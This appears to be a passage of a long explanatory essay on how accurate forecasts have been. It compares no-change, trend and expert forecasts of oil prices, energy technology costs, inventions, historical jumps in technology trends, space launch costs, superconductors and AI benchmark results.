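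*Forecasting the Price of Oil* (2013), a review by Ron Alquist, Lutz Kilian and Robert Vigfusson, found little evidence that oil futures reliably beat the no-change rule. Most tests of this look ahead by months or a few years, because few people trade contracts for delivery much later. They therefore provide little evidence about how well a futures market could forecast oil prices over a decade.

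A simple hindcast shows how well the no-change rule would have predicted oil prices ten years ahead. The table uses the annual prices that BP long published in its *Statistical Review of World Energy*, converted to 2010 dollars. The trend forecast assumes that prices change by the same percentage as in the previous decade.

| Forecast made in | For | No change | Trend continues | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
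| 1980 | 1990 | $98 | about $940 | $40 |
| 1990 | 2000 | $40 | $16 | $36 |
| 2000 | 2010 | $36 | $33 | $80 |
| 2010 | 2020 | $80 | about $175 | $35 |

The no-change forecast was closer than the trend forecast every time, although its advantage in 2010 was small and the pandemic lowered the price in 2020. It was still wrong by a factor of more than two in three of the four decades. An oil company that used it to decide whether to develop a field would have done better than one that extended the latest trend, but could still have lost most of its investment.

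## Technology costs and inventions: trend models against experts

Oil prices have no lasting trend to extend, but the costs of some technologies have fallen for decades. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether trend models or experts forecast such costs better. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, lists the six energy technologies they studied as nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, which uses electricity to make hydrogen from water. For each technology, they compared the actual cost in 2019 with forecasts that started from earlier years and looked at most ten years ahead.

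The expert forecasts came from structured surveys in which specialists gave ranges as well as central estimates. The other forecasts came from four models, each based on Moore's law or Wright's law. The models did better on both main measures. Their 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

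Both methods' median forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The researchers attribute this to new climate policies and to social and market changes across the energy sector. The trend models also missed the faster fall in costs, but by less, and their wider ranges often included the actual costs.

With only six technologies, the models would come closer for at least five about 11% of the time even if the two methods were equally good and the results were independent. The results were not fully independent, because the same policies affected several of the technologies. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from an Italian climate research centre that took part. Some of the expert ranges did contain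 the outcome.

Reviews of old expert forecasts also often find serious overconfidence, with too many outcomes outside the stated ranges, according to *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021). *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what experts had predicted in 2015.

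### Why a narrow range can cost more than a bad median

Suppose an expert and a trend model both forecast that a battery will cost 60 in ten years. The expert gives a 90% range of 50 to 72, and the model gives 25 to 144. The actual cost turns out to be 30, half of both central forecasts.

Suppose a company is planning a gas plant that will be worthless if batteries cost less than 40. For $5 million, it can buy the right to cancel the project, which would save it $50 million in that case. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model's range implies a 22% chance that batteries will be that cheap. The right is then worth about $11 million, so a company that trusts the model buys it. The expert's range implies a chance of about one in 8,000, which makes the right worth only about $6,000. A company that trusts the expert therefore doesn't buy it, and loses $50 million if batteries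 do end up costing less than 40.

A very wide range can also lead people to pay for protection they don't need. But the models' medians were usually closer to the observed values than the experts' medians were, so width alone does not explain Meng and colleagues' result. The experts also gave generally narrower ranges for 2030, so anyone who relies on those ranges will probably buy too little protection.

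### Why experts expected costs to fall slowly

Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, discuss the possibility that specialists underestimate the prospects of their own technology because they pay too much attention to the obstacles they know about and overlook ways around them. People may also find it hard to imagine how many small improvements add up. Neither explanation fits every technology, since forecasters have been too optimistic about nuclear power and about burning plants for energy while capturing the carbon dioxide.

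Judgement can also make a trend model worse. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of the cost of solar power systems from 2010 to 2020. Nine teams had produced them with the large models of energy and the economy that governments use to plan climate policy. The average projected fall in cost was 2.6% a year, and all the projected falls were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, that reduced the cost of a system by about 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

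Many models of this kind include Wright's law, but their builders also limit how fast production can grow and set a floor below which the cost cannot fall. They do so because, without limits, a model may project that solar plants will be built faster than is possible in practice. But solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors. A forecast published in 2010 that used Wright's law without these additions was far more accurate for 2020 than any of the models' projections.

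Governments that used the projections to estimate the cost of cutting emissions were treating them as forecasts, though the modelling teams can reply that they were only exploring policies. Way and colleagues acknowledge that such models have done better with mature technologies such as fossil fuels, whose costs change less.

### Hindcasts of Moore's and Wright's laws

The comparison with experts covers six technologies and one target year. Hindcasts provide much more evidence about the trend models alone. Nagy and colleagues tested six rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

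Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came close. A rule based only on the current year's production was worse over short periods. Another rule combined time with cumulative production. With so few years of data, the extra variable mostly fitted noise, so the rule fitted past costs well but forecast future costs so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules, and beer, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. For the typical technology, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year. If that square root starts at 0.2, the forecast is typically wrong by about 4% at first, by a factor of 1.2 after ten years, and by a factor of 1.6 after twenty.

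Solar power was harder to forecast. With data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the time, so the 2030 range ran from less than a tenth of the price of coal power to more than double it. The forecast suggested that solar power would probably become cheap, but it was too uncertain for an energy company to safely stop building other kinds of power plants.

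That forecast also showed costs dropping sharply in the first year. Solar prices had risen above their long-term trend, and a line fitted to the whole history starts from the trend. The random walk that Farmer and Lafond tested on 53 technologies starts from the latest price instead, and its advantage was greatest in short-term forecasts. As a demonstration, they gave about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The price had already fallen by a factor of about 2,330 since 1956.

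In a later test on 51 products, Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law the same kind of starting point. They usually fitted it to only six years of data so that they could make as many forecasts as possible. Even with future production known, Wright's law performed about as well as Moore's law, because production of most products had grown so steadily. An earlier researcher had found Wright's law much better, so the result may depend on the products and the statistical method.

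Way and colleagues count roughly 6,000 forecasts in this line of testing, covering 50 technologies and up to 20 years ahead. At every time horizon, the errors were about as large as the formulas had predicted. When they applied the method to past data on solar power, wind and batteries, most of the later costs fell within the 95% ranges. The forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the data series was short and volatile, but the ranges were correspondingly wider. These tests, too, used the actual figures for later production.

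### What the cost data leave out

The dataset used by Nagy and colleagues includes only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of published cost and production data. This excludes inventions that failed early. Suppose 100 new products each become 10% cheaper every year for five years. Sixty then continue to improve, while the other forty stall and disappear by year eight. A ten-year minimum leaves only the sixty, so extrapolating from year five looks excellent in hindsight, even though an investor at the time would have had to choose from all 100.

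Way and colleagues say that the real costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant. Oil companies have become much better at finding and extracting oil, but they have also used up the easiest deposits, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out. Capturing carbon dioxide from industrial plants has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. The good results for Moore's and Wright's laws therefore apply to technologies that have already shown steady progress, and don't mean that a new technology will progress in the same way.

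The hindcasts also measure cost per unit, even when the unit changes. Today's transistors are much better than those from 1970, and a car can become safer without becoming cheaper. A forecaster could predict the unit cost correctly and still misjudge how useful the product will be.

Experts are often the only source of forecasts for a technology too new to have a cost history. Even with some history, a forecaster has to decide which production counts as experience. In a hypothetical case, manufacturers have built 10 gigawatts of one type of electrolyser and 1 gigawatt of a second, and costs fall 20% with each doubling of experience. They then build another 7 gigawatts of the second type only. If only the second type's own production counts, its experience has doubled three times and its cost falls from 100 to 51. If production of both types counts, experience has grown only from 11 to 18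 gigawatts, and the cost falls to 85. *The structure of technological learning* found that equally defensible models of real electrolysers gave materially different forecasts with the same learning rate.

### Grading forecasts of inventions

Forecasts of inventions are usually not based on a price series, and someone has to judge whether each invention arrived. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight specialists from industry and universities to grade the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. The specialists graded each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for an absurd one. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

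About 45% of the forecasts passed. About 80% of those in computing and communications did, compared with fewer than half in other fields. The graders gave the highest grades to forecasts such as widespread business use of computers and television broadcasts from satellites directly to homes, and the lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. They often disagreed about vague forecasts, such as one of new techniques for keeping fit.

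Muehlhauser found the grading reasonable enough not to repeat, and instead examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. They also listed 25 less likely innovations separately, with chances of up to about 83%, so they presumably thought the chances on the main list were higher. If they gave each of the 100 forecasts a 92% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.47. Giving every forecast a 50% chance would have earned a much better score of 0.25.

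Kahn and Wiener's 45% hit rate shows that they were overconfident, but not whether they could tell likely inventions from unlikely ones. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so there is no baseline. The same rate would be impressive for inventions most engineers thought impossible, but poor for ones already in the laboratory.

In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found a similar gap between fields. They graded 1990s forecasts of military technology around 2020 and judged them quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons. In 2013, Fye and colleagues studied about 300 forecasts and also found that those about computers and robots did better than those about other technologies. A likely reason is that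 computing costs were falling steadily. Someone who expected the fall to continue could infer that businesses would eventually buy many computers, without knowing which ones.

### Whether something will happen, and when

Fye and colleagues found that experts had the highest share of forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the date. This difference is plausible. If engineers raise the efficiency of silicon solar cells by half a percentage point a year from 20%, a trend line predicts 25% in ten years and 35% in thirty. A physicist may be no better at dating the first milestone, but will know that the second is impossible because an ordinary silicon cell cannot convert more than about 29% of sunlight into electricity.

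*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) reached a different result with a larger collection of 761 usable long-range forecasts, taken from 16 documents about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. This is the study that marked the nearly correct forecast of Canadian women's employment as wrong. Analysts at a research firm established the outcomes of 435 forecasts, usually from at least two sources, and left out 12 whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years. A forecast counted as a hit if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

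The table gives results for the five methods with enough forecasts to compare. The third column is the share of events for which the analysts found a date, whether or not it was close to the predicted one. The last column is the average error in the predicted dates of those events.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened at all | Hit | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years |
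| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10.1 years |

Experts did worst on both questions here. This gives some further support to Fye and colleagues' finding about dates, but not to their finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen.

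Even this result is weaker evidence about experts than it seems. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single document, RAND's 1964 Delphi survey on possible breakthroughs, while the quantitative forecasts included many United Nations projections of urban and rural population. Predicting that a growing city will keep growing is easier, by any method, than predicting a general vaccine against viral diseases. Some of the 1964 forecasts were also so vague that the predicted event seemed to have happened already. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

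The success of quantitative trends also depends heavily on one document. Half of their 38 hits came from a NASA space forecast, which had 19 hits out of 28. Without it, the hit rate falls to 19 out of 50, or 38%, the same as for models. Even with it, the difference between trends and models was not statistically significant, although trends did significantly better than scenarios and experts. These tests treat every forecast as independent, which overstates the evidence when dozens come from the same authors and rest on the same assumptions.

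Mullins provides a baseline, which most collections lack: random guesses at the date would have been hits 21% of the time. Mullins concludes that every method beat this baseline, but the experts' hit rate was only 17%. The test checked only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing. The experts' shortfall was small enough to be bad luck, but that isn't evidence that they did better than guessing. Trends, models and scenarios did beat the baseline, although it is an easy one, since no serious forecaster would pick dates at random across several decades.

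The hit rate hardly changed with the length of the forecast. It was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 37% for longer ones. But the rule allowed larger errors for longer forecasts, up to three years for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one. Similar hit rates under this rule are consistent with errors in the date that grow roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast.

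A fair test of whether experts or trend models better predict if and when inventions will arrive would give both the same questions, as Meng and colleagues did for costs. It would also include inventions that seemed plausible but never arrived, because a forecaster who mentions only safe prospects will look good at predicting whether inventions arrive.

### Letting experts rate the technology and data set the rate

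A forecaster can combine experts and trends by asking experts about what they know well and using data for the rest. For example, Trancik and colleagues describe how chemists who study materials for capturing carbon dioxide can estimate how much energy a new material will need, and an engineering model can turn that estimate into a cost. Forecasters can also show experts how past improvements accumulated before asking for a forecast, which may correct their tendency to underestimate progress.

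A third approach uses experts to identify which past technologies a new one resembles. Costs have generally fallen faster for simple, standardised products because manufacturers can repeat the same task and copy improvements quickly. Solar panels are fairly simple, and a factory can make millions of identical ones for use almost anywhere. A nuclear plant has many interdependent parts, and its builders often have to adapt it to the site and to local rules. Experts can rate a new technology's design complexity and need for customisation, and the forecaster can then use the experience rate (the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles) of past technologies with similar ratings.

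Sievert and colleagues applied this idea in 2024 to plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Few existed, so there was no long cost trend to extend. The researchers divided the plants into components and had experts rate them, on the assumption that simple, standard parts would become cheaper faster than complex, customised ones. For an industry able to remove a billion tonnes a year, their central estimates for three designs were between about $340 and $375 a tonne, compared with the American government's target of less than $100.

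Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, used the ratings for plants that generate electricity from underground heat. They first collected data on all 514 conventional plants opened since 1950, including costs for 206. They estimated that costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity, a global experience rate of −20% (90% range: −41% to −3%). Developers had used the hottest and most accessible sites first, and each new site needed its own design.

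Some companies hope to escape these limits with two newer designs. One creates cracks in hot rock so that water can flow through it, and the other circulates fluid through sealed wells. Too few plants of either design exist to estimate a cost trend, so the researchers asked experts to compare them with conventional plants on two scales. A higher rating on either scale suggests slower progress.

| Type of plant | Design complexity | Need for customisation |
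|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Artificially cracked rock | 2.5 | Slightly below 2.4 |
| Sealed wells | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The new geothermal designs need slightly less adaptation to each site but are more complex. Mueller and colleagues conclude that costs are unlikely to fall rapidly worldwide. The International Energy Agency had used expert elicitation to project that costs would fall by up to 80% by 2035. Even if costs fell 20% with each doubling of capacity, an 80% fall would require about seven doublings, or roughly 150 times the starting capacity. The world added only 0.2 gigawatts of geothermal capacity in 2024, compared with 452 gigawatts of solar power.

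In this case the experts who gave numbers were much more optimistic than the data, unlike the experts on solar and wind costs. A forecaster therefore can't correct expert forecasts just by assuming that costs will fall faster than the experts say. The ratings don't require an estimate of future cost, but they are still judgements, and the small differences between the three designs leave room for error. There are also no outcomes yet against which to test the forecasts for the newer designs.

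A single global rate may also be the wrong thing to forecast. In the United States, the estimated cost of conventional geothermal plants fell 18% with each doubling, although the researchers were only about 70% confident that it had fallen at all. In New Zealand it rose 53%. American developers had large areas of similar rock, fairly stable rules, and drilling crews with oil industry experience. Nuclear power shows that the need for customisation can depend on policy. France and South Korea built series of standard reactors and kept construction costs stable or reduced them, while American utilities ordered customised plants and costs rose. An expert who rates a reactor's need for customisation is therefore partly forecasting what governments and utilities will choose to build.

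## How often trends break, and whether anyone saw it coming

Hindcasts of technology costs show the average size of forecast errors, in data that include some breaks. A forecaster also needs to know how often trends break and whether there is usually any warning. The research group AI Impacts tried to count abrupt breaks in past technologies to learn whether artificial intelligence was likely to improve in a sudden leap.

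### Counting jumps

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. They came from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora, from people hoping for a reward, and from an image search for graphs with a sudden rise. The researchers looked for historical measurements and settled on 38 trends, including the height of the tallest structure, the longest bridge span and the speed of a message across the Atlantic.

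AI Impacts measured the jump at each new record in years, by working out how long the same progress would have taken at the old rate and subtracting the time it actually took. Superconductors, for example, are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature known rose from 4.2 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 a year. In 1987 physicists found a material that superconducted at 93 kelvins. The extra 58 kelvins would have taken 141 years at the old rate but took only one, so *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts a jump of 140 years.

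AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends it examined (32%). A jump was "large" if it was worth at least a century of progress, and "robust" if the earlier trend was regular enough to make the departure clear. Ten events caused all of these jumps. Twenty trends had a jump worth at least ten years of progress, robust or not. On average, a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would give a ten-year forecast about a 1% chance of encountering one.

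The 32% is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that someone already suspected of jumping. AI Impacts therefore treats it as a loose upper bound. The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps outside that period. The trends also overlap, and four of the ten events came from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

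The size of a jump depends on the curve the researchers think the trend followed. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But British warships, which the researchers used as a guide to the earlier trend, had been growing faster than exponentially. On a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

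Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called the jumps in 12 of the technologies (24%) big. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 4 of the 50 technologies (8%).

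A researcher from AI Impacts replied that this guess seemed reasonable but might be too high. Seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had jumped were also in the AI Impacts study, and three had passed its test, slightly more than the one-third he had assumed. But entries such as "robotics" cover many technologies, so the chance for any single one should be lower. Sempere answered that big jumps were equally common among the broad and narrow entries on his list.

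Another critic thought the exercise was of little use, because almost any change looks gradual with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from. European ships improved over centuries, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. On this view, a better test is whether the people affected had time to respond. Sempere had partly allowed for this. He counted radar as a jump, even though it improved in several steps during the Second World War, because those steps came so quickly that German submarines soon lost much of their effectiveness.

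### What a count of jumps leaves out

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them easier to find in slow trends than in fast ones. If a cost has been falling 10% a year, a sudden halving equals 6.6 years of progress, which is below the ten-year threshold. To count as a century of progress, the cost would have to fall at once by a factor of about 38,000. The rarity of such jumps is therefore weak evidence that a fast-falling price, such as that of solar panels, won't suddenly drop by a large amount.

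The measure can also miss a slope change. If the same cost starts falling 25% a year, each year brings 2.7 years of progress at the old rate, so each annual figure is only 1.7 years ahead of what the old rate would predict from the year before. No single observation counts as a jump, even though after 15 years the old forecast is fifteen times the actual cost.

Land speed records followed a similar pattern. They rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-powered cars and by 164 miles per hour a year soon afterwards, but no record was more than ten years ahead when measured against average progress over the whole series. The printing press also affected the growth rate of book production more clearly than the number of books produced. The doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

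Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of these, at least one change coincided with a jump, which suggests that a jump is a warning of further fast progress. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The sample is also biased towards this result, because people were less likely to suggest a trend whose rate changed without a jump.

Cost data are more reassuring. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in their series but concluded that breaks are not large and common enough to make forecasting useless. They based this on 6,391 hindcasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. Errors shrank as they lengthened the period used to estimate each technology's rate of progress from 4 years to 16, by about as much as they would if the rate were constant. If rates had changed often, forecasts based on many past years should have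 done worse than those based only on recent years.

This evidence is limited because many of the series cover only 15 or 20 years, which leaves little time for a break and its consequences to appear. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test periods longer than 16 years. Farmer and Lafond also dropped technologies whose costs did not fall significantly, which could have removed one that improved quickly for a decade and then stopped. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

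### The fall in launch costs since 2010

Space launch is a recent example of a slope change. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, collected data on 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025. In 2024 dollars, the average cost of sending a kilogram to low orbit fell from about $87,000 to $3,900. The cost fell quickly until the early 1970s, then hardly changed until the early 1990s. A test for a single break in the relationship between cost and cumulative payload dated the break to 2010, the year SpaceX first flew its Falcon 9 rocket.

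More launches alone could not have caused this break, because each doubling of cumulative payload began to cut costs by more. Terzi and Nicoli estimate that each doubling cut costs by 17% during the Cold War and by about 44% afterwards.

Even so, the average cost has fallen since 1995 more because customers switched to cheaper rockets than because each family of rockets improved. The average rocket did not suddenly start improving much faster. Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, calculated that launch systems introduced from 1970 to 2000 cost an average of $18,500 a kilogram, in 2018 dollars, while the Falcon 9 cost $2,700. The Falcon 9 therefore caused a sudden drop in the level of the lowest available price, but a change in the slope of the average, which fell more gradually as customers switched.

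A forecaster in 2005 who extended the flat trend since 1970 would have expected a new rocket in 2010 to cost about $18,500 a kilogram, nearly seven times the actual figure for the Falcon 9. A longer history would have helped a little, because Vanguard, an American satellite launcher of the late 1950s, cost almost $1 million a kilogram. A trend line from Vanguard to the later average falls about 8% a year and gives roughly $12,000 for 2010, which is still more than four times too high.

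A forecaster who used Wright's law with the Cold War rate would also have been wrong, even if they had known exactly how much payload the world would launch. Two doublings of cumulative payload would cut costs by 31% at that rate but by 69% at the later one.

For decades, experts had expected reusable rockets to make launches cheaper, but the best-known attempt, the space shuttle, failed to do so. It was largely reusable, yet it cost about $61,700 a kilogram, more than three times the average for its era, partly because it needed so much work between flights. Launch costs later fell sharply, but reuse did not start the fall. The Falcon 9 was first reflown in 2017, and Jones wrote in 2018 that reusing it had not yet lowered costs. Terzi and Nicoli nevertheless credit partial reuse with lowering costs from 2010 onwards. The dates better fit Jones's explanation that SpaceX cut costs by making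 most parts itself, keeping the design simple with nine identical engines, and employing a smaller workforce than its rivals.

NASA's cost model, which reflected traditional government contracts, did not anticipate this. It estimated that developing the Falcon 9 would cost $1,383 million, but SpaceX spent about $443 million. The US Air Force had also justified a plan for a reusable booster by extrapolating the recent cost of its existing rockets. The National Research Council's *Reusable Booster System* (2012) warned that new companies might make those costs the wrong baseline. The warning was correct, but it came two years after the Falcon 9 first flew.

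### Warnings before the ten largest jumps

A break may have visible precursors, such as heavy investment or a physical principle that engineers already know how to use. The table lists AI Impacts' ten events in order of how clear their public precursors were, starting with the clearest.

| Event | Jump, in years of earlier progress | Precursors |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | Telegraphs on land; a failed attempt in 1857 |
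| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | The 1858 cable, which worked for about a month |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Better aircraft each year; a newspaper's cash prize |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 | Rockets gaining speed faster than aircraft |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | About 400 | Several years of construction |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design; several years of construction |
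| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 | Nuclear fission; huge investment, but in secret |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | A secret wartime project |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | 140 | A related material, one year earlier |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Over 1,000 | Unknown |

Six of the ten had precursors that the public could see, but a ship or bridge under construction gives only a few years' notice. A forecaster looking ten years ahead would have had a proven technology to work from in only four cases: the two telegraphs, the flight and the missile.

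The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time aircraft could fly that far, they had become so much faster that the 1919 flight averaged about four times the speed of the best liner. A forecaster could have seen this coming by plotting the range of aircraft as well as the speed of liners, but not by plotting liners alone. Several teams were competing for the prize by then, so many people evidently thought the flight was possible.

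The missile was predictable for a similar reason. A rocket that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest transatlantic aircraft of 1945 managed 288, so the first missile with enough range was certain to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace thinks someone watching both trends could plausibly have forecast this. But Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told senators in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union tested one with a longer range less than twelve years later.

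For nuclear weapons, expert opinion changed within a few years. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". In 1939, after the discovery of fission, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible. The American government then secretly spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) to build them. Anyone relying on the published record of explosives would have seen their power per kilogram rise about fourfold in a thousand years, and then more than two-thousandfold in 1945.

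Physicists had much less warning of the break in record superconducting temperatures. *Room Temperature Superconductivity Revolution* (Pickett, 2018) describes a letter that Bruce Friday sent to *Physics Today* in 1973. Friday drew a straight line through the record temperatures and found that it reached room temperature around the year 2840. His line implies a rise of about 0.3 kelvins a year and a record of about 27 kelvins in 1987. The record stayed at 23 kelvins for 13 years, slightly below the line, and then rose far above it.

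Experts did not do better. Many believed that theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins, although Pickett notes that theorists had found no such limit by the mid-1970s. A physicist recalls in *The Search for Higher Tc in Houston* (2017) that little American federal funding was left by 1986. That year two researchers in Switzerland found superconductivity in a ceramic, a kind of material that hardly any physicist would have bet on, according to *The battle of High Temperature Superconductivity* (2015). The ceramic's transition temperature was only modestly above the old trend, but the discovery showed others where to look, and the 93-kelvin material followed within a year.

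Even strong precursors were a better guide to what would happen than to when, as with Shell's expectation of an oil shock. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which failed in 1858, had shown that a message could cross the ocean by wire, but the second working cable took another eight years. Investors had lost confidence, and the American businessman Cyrus Field had to keep raising money for new attempts. The date depended partly on Field's persistence, which forecasters could not have predicted from a trend line or a physical principle.

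### How long a new slope takes to show

If nobody anticipates a slope change, forecasters have to detect it in the data, where ordinary fluctuations can hide it for years. Suppose the drift in a technology's log cost changes from −0.10 to −0.20 a year, so that the cost falls by 18% a year instead of 9.5%. Suppose also that yearly noise is 15%, as Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar panels. One year of unusually fast decline is then weak evidence of a new trend, because noise alone often moves the cost by more than the change in slope does.

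Averaging over several years reduces the noise. If the shocks are independent, the standard error (typical random error) of an average over n years is 15/√n percentage points. It is 15 points after one year, 7.5 after four and 5 after nine. The ten-point difference therefore takes nine years to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for calling a change real. By then a forecast based on the old slope is about two and a half times the true cost.

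In general, the wait equals (2 × noise ÷ change in slope)². A change half as large takes four times as long to detect, or 36 years. If noise is only 2.5%, a ten-point change stands out after one observation. Castle and colleagues used that level of noise in their simulations, which is why they could detect new growth rates so quickly.

Nine years is also an optimistic estimate. Even after nine years, random noise will keep the measured difference below the threshold half the time. The calculation assumes the forecaster knows the old rate exactly. If the forecaster has to estimate it by averaging 20 years of data, the wait rises to more than 16 years. Correlated shocks, which Farmer and Lafond found in real cost data, lengthen the wait too, because one lucky shock can produce several good years in a row.

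Lowering the threshold to one standard error would cut the nine-year wait to less than three. But if nothing had changed, chance would produce a fall that large about one time in six. Someone watching 53 steady technologies would wrongly announce a faster decline in about eight of them, compared with about one at the higher threshold.

Forecasting remains hard even after a break has been identified. Terzi and Nicoli ran a hindcast of launch costs using data up to 2015, five years after the break. Their most accurate version stayed within its margin of error until 2023, but they concluded that their method tends to underestimate how far costs will fall.

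### Predicted breaks that never came

A list of jumps that happened cannot show how often the same precursors appeared and no jump followed. The shuttle had heavy investment and a sensible engineering principle behind it, but a forecaster who took those as signs of a coming break would have predicted cheap spaceflight several decades too early. Even after launch costs began to fall, some forecasts were far too optimistic. Jones cites a 2016 report that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, expected costs to reach $10 a pound (about $22 a kilogram) by 2025. The average that year was more than a hundred times higher.

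Superconductor research produced false alarms both before and after the real break. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity* describes a model by the physicist William Little in which organic molecules might superconduct at up to about 2,200 kelvins. Nobody has found such a material. The same work includes a forecast that the record superconducting temperature would exceed 300 kelvins, a little above room temperature, by 2011.

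Quickly recognising the break of 1986–87 could also have led to a bad long-run forecast. The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure rose from 35 kelvins in 1986 to 133 in 1993, or 14 a year. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected room-temperature superconductors by about 2005, but the record did not move for more than three decades. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues raised it to 151 kelvins by squeezing the 1993 material at very low temperature and then suddenly releasing the pressure (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, 2026). One of their samples showed signs of superconductivity at 172 kelvins, but they could not reproduce the result.

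## AI capabilities: trend lines, surveys and bets

AI models improve so quickly that forecasts of their capabilities can usually be checked within a few years. Most of the AI forecasts that researchers have scored looked only one to four years ahead, so they are not direct evidence of ten-year accuracy. But AI progress sped up in 2024, partway through the period many of them covered, so they are a recent test of how forecasters handle a slope change.

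### A tournament in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 people. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, usually on short-run questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 questions that had an answer by 2025, four of which concerned the abilities of AI models. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

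| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But all four misses reflect the same general improvement in language models, so they are not independent.

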